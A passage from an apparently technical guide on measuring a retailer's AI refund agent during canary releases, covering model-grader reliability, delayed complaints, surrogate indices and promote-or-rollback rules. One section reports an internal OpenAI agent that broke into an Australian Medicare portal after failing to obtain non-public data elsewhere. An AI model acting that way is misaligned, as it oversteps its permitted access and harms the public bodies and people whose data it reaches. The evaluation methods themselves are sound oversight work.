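Rewording the grader's instructions can also change its verdicts. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 models 880 items with two differently worded versions of the same request. They also repeated each request unchanged to subtract the model's ordinary inconsistency. On average, rewording reduced agreement by a further 18.1 points for ratings of coherence from 1 to 5, 5.7 points for yes/no questions about facts, and 3.4 to 4.5 points for choices between two answers. This supports using yes/no questions in the rubric. But a loss of 5.7 points would still change about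 57 verdicts in 1,000 cases, more than the 40 cases the new version gets wrong. Changes in opposite directions would partly cancel in the total.

Results from smaller tests differ on how serious this is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in five of 20 cases, but the test used only ten questions and two models. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) found that one model gave the same verdict on 92% of 299 conversations when its prompt was changed, while different models gave the same verdict on 77–90%. Replacing the grader's model may therefore change more verdicts than rewording its prompt.

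### What graders do well

Graders do better on narrow questions that have a checkable answer. *iPrefBench* (2026) used a model to score agents operating mobile apps and compared its answers with human labels on 100 runs. The model matched the human labels on 95.7% of individual criteria, with a kappa of 0.89, and a second model agreed with the first on 95.9%. This agreement is strong, but only one person labeled each run, so the study doesn't show how often people would agree with each other. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of people gave the same pass/fail label to a run only 88.4% of the time. If the retailer's reviewers disagree that often, some of a grader's apparent errors may be the reviewers' mistakes.

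The strongest models in Norman and colleagues' study show the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.88 on questions with objectively correct answers but only 0.49 on human preferences between chat answers. The advantage depends on the model. Llama 3.3 70B did worse on the objective questions (0.28) than on preferences (0.47). Checkable answers may also reduce a grader's favoritism toward its own answers. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found little such favoritism when the grader could compare answers with a passage of text.

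Graders are also fast and cheap. Mohammadi's took about ten seconds per run on one workstation, so it could score a week of canary cases in three hours. Soumik's comparisons cost about $0.001 to $0.015 each, though full traces are longer and would cost more. At that price, the retailer can score every case in every language and at every hour, including rare kinds of return that a sample of 250 might miss.

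This coverage makes a grader useful even when its estimate of the error rate is poor. Reviewers who read the 72 cases it flags would find 24 mistakes, compared with about three in 72 random cases. The grader can also give early warning of a severe regression. If a new version got 12% of cases wrong, the grader would flag about 17 of the first day's 143 cases, compared with about nine for the old version. That gap is almost three standard errors, which is enough to pause the rollout and read the flagged cases. A rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% would add only about two flags on the first day.

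### Measuring the grader again

Suppose the new version writes longer, more confident replies, which make the grader more lenient. The grader now catches 45% of the new version's mistakes and falsely flags 3% of its correct cases. It therefore flags 18 wrong cases and about 29 correct ones, for a reported error rate of 4.7%. The old version's reported rate is 6.1%, so the new version looks better even though it makes twice as many mistakes.

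Correcting with the old version's sensitivity and specificity gives (0.0468 + 0.95 − 1)/0.55, or about −0.6%. A negative error rate is impossible, so the retailer would know something was wrong. A smaller change in the grader's behavior could produce a believable but incorrect figure. Correcting with the rates measured on the new version gives (0.0468 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.45 + 0.97 − 1), or 4%.

The retailer therefore has to measure the grader separately on each version, using cases that people labeled without seeing the grader's verdict. It should give those people the same material the grader gets, as *MM-ToolSandBox* does. Otherwise, a disagreement may only mean that either the people or the grader had a record the other lacked.

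In *Skill Coverage* (2026), two people first label a sample independently to see whether the rubric gives repeatable answers. The researchers then compare the grader's labels with the human labels, and only after that freeze the prompt, the evidence format and the rule that turns answers into labels. The retailer should do the same before the canary starts, and should also fix the exact version of the grader's model.

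Even updating the software that runs a grader can change its verdicts. Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test two months later on a newer version of the software, with the same model and essentially the same prompt. The grader flagged 23 of the 100 correct runs, down from 33. It also flagged fewer faults, with the largest drop, for one kind of fault, being 54 percentage points. The step-by-step grader was much more stable and repeated 392 of its 400 verdicts.

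The retailer can detect such changes by keeping a few hundred labeled cases and rescoring them whenever the grader's model, prompt or software changes. This takes no new human work, but it won't show how a new agent's style affects the grader's scores, because the old agent wrote those cases. If the grader changes during a canary, the retailer should rescore both the canary and the control with the new grader and remeasure its error rates on each.

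Sensitivity is the hardest rate to measure because a random sample contains so few wrong cases. If the grader catches six of the ten wrong cases in a sample of 250, its true sensitivity could be from about 31% to 83%. The retailer can narrow that range by adding mistakes from random samples in later weeks, as long as neither the agent nor the grader has changed. Adding mistakes that reviewers found by reading the grader's flags would inflate the estimate, because the grader caught all of those.

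## Complaints and harms that arrive late

Reviewers and model graders judge a case from the records that exist soon after it closes. Other evidence arrives later, when a customer reads a bank statement or an auditor counts the stock. This evidence reflects actual harm, including kinds that nobody thought to put in a rubric. But most of it arrives after a canary normally ends, and an incomplete count can make the worse version look better.

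### What the retailer can count later

| Measure | What it counts | Assumed delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat contact | Cases in which the customer writes or calls again about the same return | 1–7 days | Customers who gave up |
| Reopened case | Closed cases whose result staff had to change | 3–14 days | Errors nobody reported |
| Complaint | Cases in which the customer objects to the result | Half within 12 days | Customers who were overpaid |
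| Chargeback | Purchases that the customer's bank reverses | 1–3 months | Customers who don't dispute the charge |
| Audit finding | Refunds that don't match the stock or the accounts | 1–3 months | False statements in replies |
| Incident | Serious harm that leads to an investigation | Hours to months | Harm nobody looks for |

A chargeback happens when a customer disputes a payment with the bank that issued the card and the bank takes the money back from the seller. The delays in the table are assumptions, and the retailer should replace them with figures from its own past cases.

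Repeat contacts arrive first but are the least specific sign of failure. A customer may write again only to ask when a correct refund will arrive, so the retailer should compare the canary's repeat-contact rate with the control's rather than count every contact as a failure. Both rates have to include phone calls, because a customer the agent didn't help may call instead of writing again.

Waiting longer doesn't reveal errors that nobody reports. Overpaid customers seldom complain, so complaints and thumbs-down ratings can fall even as overpayments rise. The retailer needs the refund check or a stock audit to find the overpayments.

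### Containment rate

The containment rate is the share of contacts that an agent never passes to a person. A company can calculate it as soon as conversations end, and it relates directly to staffing costs. Commonwealth Bank gives a similar figure. iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* reports that about 84.6% of the bank's self-service messaging interactions in May 2026 were "resolved end-to-end" in the messaging channel. To show that those customers' problems were solved, the bank would also need to know how many of them contacted it again.

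An unhelpful agent can raise its containment rate by making staff harder to reach. Suppose the old version of the retailer's agent passes 200 of 1,000 cases to staff, a containment rate of 80%. A new version passes on only 100, which raises the rate to 90%. The new version solves the problem for 10 of the 100 customers who no longer reach staff. Another 70 write or call again within a week, and 20 give up.

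The retailer can measure containment better by excluding contained cases that led to another contact within seven days. If the old version had 40 such cases among its 800 contained cases, its adjusted rate is 760 of 1,000, or 76%. The new version also has 40, plus the additional 70, so its adjusted rate is 790 of 1,000, or 79%. This reduces the measured gain from 10 points to 3. The real gain is only 1 point, because the 20 customers who gave up still count as contained. The refund and refusal checks can identify some of those customers.

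Commonwealth Bank has also had trouble interpreting call volumes. ITPro reported that in July 2025 the bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, calls were increasing, and the bank was offering overtime and directing team leaders to answer the phones.

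The bank reversed the cuts in August. It told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", but did not mention call volumes in that statement. The union says management admitted it had not properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for months. Lee's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* cites an Australian Financial Review report that the bank had conceded calls had risen.

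Both claims about calls could be true. The bot may have handled 2,000 calls a week that staff would otherwise have taken, while other calls grew by more. Separating those effects would take a comparison with similar callers who didn't get the bot, because counts before and after the launch combine them. The accounts don't show that the bot gave wrong answers, so the case is better evidence of a premature staffing decision than of a semantic failure. The bank has since expanded its use of AI. Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* relays a Bloomberg report that hundreds of outsourced jobs supporting the bank's online chat had gone by July 2026.

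### How a reporting lag reverses the result

Suppose 30% of the retailer's wrong cases eventually lead to a complaint, whichever version handled them. The delay follows an exponential distribution with a median of 12 days, so half of the complaints arrive within 12 days, half of the rest within another 12, and so on. The share that has arrived *t* days after a case closes is:

share = 1 − 2^(−t/12)

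After 14 days, the canary has handled 2,000 cases and gotten 80 wrong, which will eventually produce 24 complaints. Some of those cases closed two weeks ago and others closed today. If they closed at an even rate, the average share of complaints that has arrived is:

1 − (1 − 2^(−14/12)) / (14 × ln 2 / 12) = 0.314

The canary has therefore received about 0.314 × 24 = 7.5 complaints, or 0.38% of its cases.

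The control has been running for months. Its dashboard divides complaints received in the last 14 days by cases closed in those 14 days. Late complaints about earlier cases make up for those still to come about recent ones, so the rate stays at 2% × 30% = 0.6%. The new version's complaint rate looks more than a third lower, even though it makes twice as many mistakes.

A shorter canary would look even better. After one week, it would have received about 2 of an eventual 12 complaints, or 0.21% of cases. If the canary kept running, its rate would reach the control's 0.6% only after about 28 days. Google's rule that a metric's interval must fit within the canary doesn't prevent this error, because both dashboards use a 14-day interval and the canary is 14 days old.

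### Comparing cases of the same age

The simplest remedy is to compare cohorts, which are groups of cases that closed in the same period. The retailer takes control cases that closed in the same 14 days as the canary's and counts only the complaints about those cases. By day 14, it would have received about 3.8 complaints per 2,000 control cases, compared with 7.5 for the canary, so the new version's complaint rate now correctly appears about twice as high.

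The complaint counts are still small. Even if the new version were no worse than the old one, the canary would receive eight or more complaints about 4% of the time. A retailer that set its alarm at eight complaints would therefore have few false alarms, but it would detect a doubled error rate only about half the time.

The retailer can count more complaints from the same 2,000 cases by waiting until every case reaches a fixed age. The last column below uses all 38,000 control cases from those 14 days.

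| When the retailer counts | Day the count is ready | Canary complaints | Complaints per 2,000 control cases | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of the canary | 14 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| When every case is 14 days old | 28 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| When every case is 30 days old | 44 | 19.8 | 9.9 | 2.2 |
| When every case is 60 days old | 74 | 23.3 | 11.6 | 2.4 |

Most of the improvement comes in the first 30 days after the canary. Waiting another 30 days adds only about 3.5 complaints, because most have already arrived.

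### Modeling the delay

Online advertisers have a similar problem when they measure what share of clicks lead to a purchase, because a purchase may come long after the click. *Display advertising* (2017) reports delays from a few milliseconds to months. A click without a purchase is censored if the observation ended before the person had time to buy, so its final result is still unknown.

Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, added a second model that estimates the delay. It helps to distinguish a user who probably won't buy from one for whom it is too early to tell. For the retailer, let *p* be the chance that a case eventually leads to a complaint. The chance that a case of age *t* has produced no complaint yet is:

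(1 − p) + p × 2^(−t/12)

The first term covers customers who will never complain, and the second covers those who will complain but haven't yet. A case that closed yesterday therefore provides almost no evidence about *p*, while two months without a complaint is good evidence that the customer won't complain.

When complaints are rare, the retailer can use a shortcut and add up, over all its cases, the chance that a complaint would already have arrived if one were coming. For the canary's 2,000 cases, this is 2,000 × 0.314, or about 628. The canary's estimated complaint rate is then 7.5/628, or 1.2%, and the same calculation gives 0.6% for the control. The model corrects the bias on day 14 but doesn't add evidence, and the canary's 95% interval of 1.2% plus or minus about 0.9 points still includes the control's rate.

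The result also depends on how the delays are distributed. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) points out that real delays are often periodic and don't follow the exponential curve that Chapelle assumed. Its model learns the distribution from the data and predicted purchases better than the exponential model on a real data set. The retailer's complaints might cluster around the dates of monthly card statements. The retailer can allow for this by taking cases that closed at least three months ago and calculating what share of their complaints had arrived by each age.

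A new version can also change the delay itself. Suppose its replies tell customers that "refunds can take a few weeks", so the median delay before a complaint rises from 12 days to 20. The canary would then have about 5.0 complaints by day 14, and the model, if it still used the old delay, would estimate a rate of 0.8%. The new version's complaint rate would look a third higher than the old one's when it is actually double. Comparing cohorts on day 14 gives the same ratio, 5.0 to 3.8. Once every case is 60 days old, the counts are 21.0 and 11.6, so the longer follow-up mostly corrects the error.

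### Predicting the late outcome with a surrogate index

A surrogate is a proxy metric for a late outcome, as tumor size is for survival in cancer trials. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one prediction. The surrogate index is the expected late outcome, given the early measures *S* and whatever the team knew about the case beforehand, *X*:

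surrogate index = E[Y | S, X]

Here *Y* is the late outcome, such as whether the customer complains within 60 days. The retailer would use the index as follows:

1. Take old cases that closed at least 60 days ago, so that it knows which ones led to complaints.
2. Fit a model that predicts complaints from what happened in the first week, such as repeat contacts and reopened cases, and from the order value and the number of items.
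3. Apply the model to canary and control cases once they are a week old.
4. Compare the average predictions for the two versions.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training program in California. They used data from three sites to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted later employment, then predicted the program's effect at a fourth site. Six quarters of data gave an estimate close to the measured nine-year effect, with standard errors 35% smaller. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a marketing study, found that after the first month, the method gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue.

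The method depends on three conditions. The groups of cases that get each version must not differ systematically in any other way, which the retailer can ensure by assigning cases at random. The link between early measures and complaints must be the same in the old cases as in the canary. Most importantly, the early measures must capture the change's whole effect on complaints. Once the retailer knows the early measures and the other facts about a case, learning which version handled the case must not help the retailer predict a complaint.

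A new version can easily break the last condition. Suppose that, with the old version, 100 of every 1,000 customers write again within a week. Four of those 100 later complain, as do two of the other 900. The new version ends every reply with "Your refund is complete and you don't need to do anything else", and only 60 customers write again. An index based on repeat contacts alone would predict 60 × 4% + 940 × 0.22%, or about 4.5 complaints per 1,000 cases, compared with six for the old version. But the message only reduced repeat contacts. The new version makes twice as many mistakes, so it will eventually get 12 complaints per 1,000 cases.

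Adding the refund check to the early measures would catch the problem in this example, because the check detects wrong amounts regardless of what the customer does. It would not catch the problem if the new version more often told customers a false returns rule. Those customers would complain weeks later, when the retailer refused their next return, and the early measures would have shown nothing unusual.

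The retailer can't test this condition during the canary, because the test would require the late outcomes it is trying to predict. It can check afterward whether the index predicted the complaints that arrived. Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of indexes that have matched long-term results in several studies.

Customers also differ in ways the retailer has not measured. Persistent customers may be more likely both to write again and to complain. If so, the retailer's old data would exaggerate how many complaints it could prevent by reducing repeat contacts. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains how such confounding can lead to a surrogate paradox, in which a change increases early engagement but reduces long-term retention. Both that paper and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develop methods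 for confounded data.

### How well early results predict later ones

Online platforms have the most experience with this question. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that changes rarely look good at first and turn out bad, or the reverse. They also found it hard to improve on an "autosurrogate", the early value of the late metric. For the retailer, that would be complaints within 14 days.

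The exceptions are more relevant to an AI agent. Participants said reversals were more common when a change affected the quality of content. When Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant, people first put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. When Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking for a random group of users, their activity was higher after one month but lower after two years. A less accurate agent could similarly get more messages per customer at first, and a team that counted messages as engagement would mistake the increase for an improvement.

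Autosurrogates also work less well for infrequent events, such as travel bookings, and for radical changes to a product. Complaints are infrequent, and replacing an agent's model may be a radical change. Sigerson and colleagues add that an index learned from one class of experiments may not work for another. If the retailer learned its index from small prompt edits, it should therefore be cautious about using that index to evaluate a new model.

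Netflix's results show how much accuracy a team might lose by deciding early. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared the index with results after two months and found that their statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. Most tests showed no significant effect on either measure, which made agreement easier. The two-month results supported 79% of the changes a team would have launched based on the index. The index also missed 35% of the changes a team would have launched based on the two-month results. A streaming service can tolerate those errors more easily than a retailer whose agent might send money to the wrong account.

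### Soak periods, holdbacks and follow-up

How long a team waits between rollout stages (the soak period) should depend on how late it expects failures to appear. On the retailer's assumed curve, half of the complaints about a case arrive within 12 days, 80% within 28 and 95% within 52. A soak period of one or two days would mainly reveal crashes and other failures that appear almost immediately.

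During a soak, the retailer can keep sending 5% of its traffic to the new version or return all traffic to the old one. Keeping the 5% on the new version produces more cases to compare, but also 20 additional wrong refunds a week if the new version is worse. Returning all traffic to the old version stops new harm while the retailer follows existing cases. This option suits changes that could cause severe failures, such as giving the agent permission to pay refunds to a new account.

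A holdback keeps a small group on the old version after promotion. If the retailer held back 5% of customers, the old version would handle 1,000 cases a week and provide a comparison for as long as the retailer needed one. The retailer should assign versions by customer rather than by case, so that a customer who returns next month gets the same version. Otherwise, the new version may receive complaints that the old one caused.

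Holdbacks let a team promote sooner, but they don't protect the other 95% of customers. The team also has to maintain two versions, and if the new one is better, some customers go without it. According to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms usually reserve long-term holdbacks for their most important changes because of the engineering work. Even a few are valuable because they show whether an early measure predicts the late outcome.

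The retailer should also follow every promoted case to a fixed age, such as 56 days. This reveals escaped failures, which are failures discovered only after the team promoted the version that caused them. Suppose the retailer promotes the new version to all traffic at the start of week 7. At the end of week 9, its records would look like this, with 20,000 cases in each row:

| Week cases closed | Version | Complaints by age 7 days | By 14 days | By 28 days | By 56 days |
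|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | 40 | 67 | 96 | 115 |
| 5 | Old | 40 | 67 | 96 | – |
| 7 | New | 80 | 133 | – | – |
| 8 | New | 80 | – | – | – |

Each column compares cases of the same age, so the doubling is obvious in the 7-day column. A chart of all complaints by arrival date would have shown only an 18% rise in week 7, from 120 to about 141, because most of that week's complaints were about cases the old version had handled.

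### Harm that nobody was looking for

These methods depend on someone eventually reporting the harm. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government learned of it only after OpenAI had searched its own records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in Australia's parliament.

The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its task was to research medical spending. On June 19, it tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

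| Event | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaches the portal | June 19 | 0 |
| OpenAI has documented the breach internally | By August 12 | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | September 10 | 83 |
| Services Australia's security team sees the email | September 11 | 84 |
| Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | September 15 | 88 |

OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs. The government's systems had not detected it, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

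The case shows that a harm can remain unknown for weeks even when the developer has a record of the run. It doesn't show how long a release team would take to find such a failure, because the agent was not part of a canary. A 30-day follow-up that relied on outside reports would have missed the incident. The retailer should therefore search its old traces whenever it discovers a new kind of failure, and keep them long enough to do so. It should also record each incident under the date it happened and the version that caused it. If OpenAI had dated this incident by its discovery, its records would have placed the problem in August instead of June.

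### The cost of waiting

Suppose the retailer keeps the canary at 5% of traffic for another 30 days while complaints arrive. If the new version gets 4% of cases wrong, the canary causes about 86 more wrong refunds in that time than the old version would. Promoting it to all traffic at the start of those 30 days would cause about 1,700 extra wrong refunds instead of 86, including 170 severe ones.

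But waiting does harm if the new version is better. If the new version got only 1% of cases wrong, keeping the other customers on the old one for those 30 days would cause about 810 more wrong refunds. Waiting also ties up the canary, which delays other improvements. The retailer can't know whether waiting helps or hurts until the evidence arrives, so it has to decide beforehand what it will do with an incomplete count.

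## Deciding whether to promote, hold or roll back

Before the canary starts, a release team can write a decision rule that names one primary metric, a few guardrail metrics, and the results that lead to promotion, a hold or a rollback. A hold keeps the new version at its current share of traffic while the team gathers more evidence. Writing the rule in advance keeps the team from choosing the most favorable metric afterward. OpenAI's 2025 commitment on qualitative signals did not remove this risk because it set no threshold.

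A guardrail metric can block promotion no matter how good the other metrics are. The retailer wants its new version because it saves $3 a case in staff time and model fees, so its primary metric is the total cost of a case, including the cost of any failure. Its guardrails limit incorrectly handled cases, hand-offs to staff and repeat contacts.

### Spotify's rule

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rule Spotify uses to recommend whether to release a change. The rule sorts metrics into four kinds.

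| Kind of metric | Requirement for release | Spotify example | Retailer example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | At least one is significantly better | Minutes of music played | Total cost per case |
| Guardrail | All are significantly better than a set limit of harm | Minutes of podcasts played | Share of wrong cases |
| Deterioration | None is significantly worse | Share of users with a crash | False statements that reviewers find |
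| Quality | No sign of a faulty comparison | Split of users between versions | Share of cases sent to the canary |

In the Spotify example, the podcast guardrail prevents a change from increasing music listening at the expense of podcasts. Spotify also tests every success and guardrail metric for deterioration.

The quality check catches unfair comparisons. The retailer expects the canary to receive 1,000 of 20,000 cases, typically give or take about 31 by chance. If only 900 are recorded, something other than chance is probably the cause. The new version may have stalled on the missing cases before the system recorded them, so the retailer should hold the rollout until it knows why they are missing.

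Some companies instead combine their metrics into a single score, called an overall evaluation criterion. Schultzberg and colleagues point out that designing such a score usually takes long research and broad agreement, and that a complicated one is hard to interpret. The retailer's total cost per case is a simple score of this kind, but it still needs guardrails.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

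Suppose reviewers read 200 cases from each version and find eight errors in the new version and four in the old one. The new version's error rate is 2 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from −1.3 to +5.3. The difference is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show the new version is as good as the old one, because the data are also compatible with it making more than three times as many mistakes.

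An ordinary significance test assumes that the versions are equal and rejects that assumption only when the data provide strong evidence against it. A small sample seldom provides enough evidence, so a test with 200 cases per version would usually miss the retailer's doubled error rate.

A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the new version is worse by at least some margin *m*. The new version passes only if the data contradict this:

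starting assumption: e(new) − e(old) ≥ m

to pass: upper 95% bound on e(new) − e(old) < m

Here *e* is the error rate, and the bound is one-sided. In the example the bound is 4.8 points, which exceeds the margin of 1 point, so the new version fails. A small sample now makes a release less likely to pass rather than more likely.

If both versions really get 2% of cases wrong, the number of cases needed from each for an 80% chance of passing is approximately:

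n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 2,400

The 1.645 replaces the 1.96 in the earlier sample-size formula because this test is one-sided. The canary would take 17 days to produce 2,400 cases. But the refund check also labels the control's 19,000 cases a week, and with that much data on the old version, the retailer needs only about 1,300 canary cases, which take nine days. Testing for failures that only a reader can find takes more labor, since reading 4,800 cases at ten minutes each takes 800 hours.

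The margin should reflect how much harm the retailer can accept, but a team can choose a wide one to make the test easier to pass. With 20,000 cases from each version and observed error rates of 2% for the old version and 2.5% for the new one, the new version would pass with a 1-point margin even though its error rate is significantly higher. Spotify also tests for deterioration, which guards against overly wide margins.

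### How many guardrails to use

Every additional guardrail gives a sound version another chance to fail. If each of ten independent guardrails has 80% power, a sound version passes all ten only 0.8¹⁰ = 11% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by dividing the acceptable chance of rejecting a sound version, here 20%, by the number of guardrails plus one for the success metrics. (Adding deterioration and quality tests requires a slightly stricter correction.) With three guardrails, each test needs 95% power. The retailer then needs about 2,200 canary cases, or 16 days, instead of about 1,300 cases.

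In their simulation with five independent success metrics and five independent guardrails, the complete rule approved a truly better version 26% of the time without corrections and 86% of the time with them. Significance levels need correcting for the success metrics, because one lucky result among them is enough to count as a success, but not for the guardrails, because a bad version has to pass every one.

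Teams often leave out a guardrail because it needs too many cases. Schultzberg and colleagues argue that if teams still consider that metric when they decide, leaving it out only means they manage its risk badly. The retailer has this problem with false statements in replies. If 2% of the old version's replies contain one, 500 randomly chosen reviews per version could support a margin no smaller than about 2.2 percentage points. The retailer can instead treat false statements as a deterioration metric, which would catch a large rise, but nobody should describe a pass as proof that the replies are no worse.

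### Severity weights

A severity weight is the cost assigned to one failure of a given kind. Suppose an ordinary wrong refund costs the retailer $20 and a severe one costs $2,000.

| Average cost per case | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failures | 1.8% × $20 = $0.36 | 3.6% × $20 = $0.72 |
| Severe failures | 0.2% × $2,000 = $4.00 | 0.4% × $2,000 = $8.00 |
| All failures | $4.36 | $8.72 |

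The failure cost rises by $4.36 a case, more than the $3 saving, so promotion would cost the retailer a net $1.36 a case, or $27,200 a week at full traffic. If the retailer priced every error at $20, the failure cost would rise only from $0.40 to $0.80 a case, and promotion would appear to save it $52,000 a week.

The weights also help set the non-inferiority margin. One wrong case in ten is severe, so the average wrong case costs 0.9 × $20 + 0.1 × $2,000 = $218. A saving of $3 per case would therefore offset an increase in the error rate of 3/218, or about 1.4 percentage points. With a margin of 1 point, the additional errors cost at most $2.18 per case, leaving a net gain of at least $0.82.

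The retailer shouldn't estimate the failure cost from the severe cases in the canary. It expects four in 1,000 cases, and one more or fewer changes the estimate by $2 a case. With this method, it would need over 50,000 canary cases, about a year's worth, for an 80% chance of showing that the new version costs more overall. Multiplying the error rate by $218 is much more precise, but it assumes that a tenth of errors remain severe, so the retailer has to watch severe failures separately.

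The weights are guesses, since nobody knows exactly what it costs when a refund goes to a stranger and the customer leaves. But the retailer often needs to know only whether that cost is above or below a break-even value. The new version loses money if a severe failure costs more than $1,320. If everyone's estimates are above that, the exact figure doesn't matter. If some people estimate $1,000 and others $2,000, the retailer can't use the weights to settle the decision.

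A more serious problem is that, under this calculation, a large enough saving can justify any harm. If the new version saved $5 a case, promotion would come out ahead by $0.64 a case, even though full traffic would bring 40 more severe failures a week. The retailer would get the savings while its customers bore much of the harm.

A separate veto prevents that trade. In the assurance scheme that Hsu and colleagues propose for banks, an agent that fails a safety minimum can't be approved, however well it performs on average. Where to set the minimum is also a judgment, but people can see and debate it more easily than a weight inside a total.

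### The rule of three

The retailer can't veto a new version over a single severe failure of a kind the old version also has. The old version fails severely in 0.2% of cases, so an equally good new version would have an 86% chance of at least one severe failure over 1,000 cases. A veto after one case makes sense for forbidden actions that the old version has never taken, such as splitting a $300 refund into two payments to avoid approval. For other severe failures, the retailer needs a limit on the rate.

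Even a canary with no severe failures puts a limit on how high the rate could be. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is about −*p*, so the bound is:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after 1,000 cases without a severe failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which is higher than the old version's. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the retailer needs 3,000 cases without a severe failure, or three weeks of canary traffic. It also has to check every case fully, because a reply that nobody has read could contain a seriously false statement.

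Even a very safe version can fail this requirement. With a true severe failure rate of 0.02%, a tenth of the old version's, it would have at least one severe failure in 3,000 cases about 45% of the time. After one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the retailer would need about 4,700 cases to show a rate below 0.1%. The retailer might reserve this standard for large changes in permission, such as letting the agent pay refunds above $200 without approval.

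### How sure to be before promoting

Let *h* be the probability that the new version is harmful, given all the evidence so far. Suppose that promoting a harmful version costs ten times as much as holding back a good one. If a wrong hold costs 1 unit, the expected cost of promotion is 10*h* and the expected cost of a hold is 1 − *h*. Promotion is better when:

10h < 1 − h

h < 1/11, or about 9%

If a wrong promotion is *r* times as bad as a wrong hold, a team should promote when the probability that the version is harmful is below 1/(r + 1). When the two mistakes are equally bad, the team should promote whenever the version is more likely to be good than harmful.

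The probability *h* is not a test's p-value, because it also depends on how often releases are harmful in the first place. Suppose one in five of the retailer's past releases doubled the error rate. The 200-case comparison returns "no significant difference" for about 80% of harmful versions and 95% of harmless ones. After such a result:

h = (0.2 × 0.80) / (0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 17%

The retailer should hold. If the new version instead passes the non-inferiority test with 2,400 cases from each version, the retailer can promote it, because *h* is then at most (0.2 × 0.05)/(0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.80), or about 1.5%.

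### Repeated looks and early rollback

Teams usually watch a canary every day, which gives chance repeated opportunities to produce a false alarm. If a team tests two identical versions at ten evenly spaced times and uses the ordinary 5% level each time, it will find a "significant" difference at some point about 19% of the time. A sequential test allows for repeated looks. The retailer can run a simple one on the results of the refund check:

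1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Multiply the score by 2 for every wrong case, because a version with a 4% error rate produces one twice as often as a version with a 2% rate.
3. Multiply it by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98, for every correct case.
4. Roll back if the score reaches 20.

If the new version really gets 2% of cases wrong, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Someone who starts with $1 has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20, because otherwise gamblers would end up with more than $1 on average. The chance of a false rollback is therefore at most 5%, however often the retailer checks the score.

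If the new version gets 4% wrong, the score takes on average about 420 cases, or three days, to reach 20. By then the canary has made about 17 wrong refunds, instead of the 40 it would make in a week. The retailer should take the 2% from the control's current results, because a holiday rush could raise both versions' error rates.

The decision to promote can wait for a single test at the end. In their simulation, Schultzberg and colleagues run deterioration and quality tests ten times during the experiment but test the success and guardrail metrics only once. Spinnaker's suggested thresholds work similarly, in that a canary can fail on any run but can pass only on the last one.

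Rolling back may also need less evidence than promoting, because a mistaken rollback only delays a useful release, while a mistaken promotion extends the harm to the other 95% of customers. If one release in five is harmful, the odds of harm start at 1 to 4, and a score of 4 makes them even. The retailer could roll back at that score, which a bad version would reach in about a day and a half on average. But up to a quarter of sound versions would also reach it, so rolling back this early would waste much of the team's work.

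### The cost of too much caution

The retailer should check whether its own figures support a ten-to-one cost ratio. Holding back a good version for one week forgoes $3 on each of 19,000 cases, or $57,000. Promoting the bad version loses $1.36 on each of those cases, or about $26,000 a week. The bad version would have to stay in use for 22 weeks to cost ten times as much as a one-week hold.

If the retailer expected to find the fault within eight weeks, the ratio would be about 3.6 and the threshold for promotion about 22%. The 17% chance of harm after the 200-case comparison would then be low enough to promote. A team that insists on a ratio of ten has to identify either harms that its weights leave out, such as a lasting loss of trust, or a fault that could stay hidden for months.

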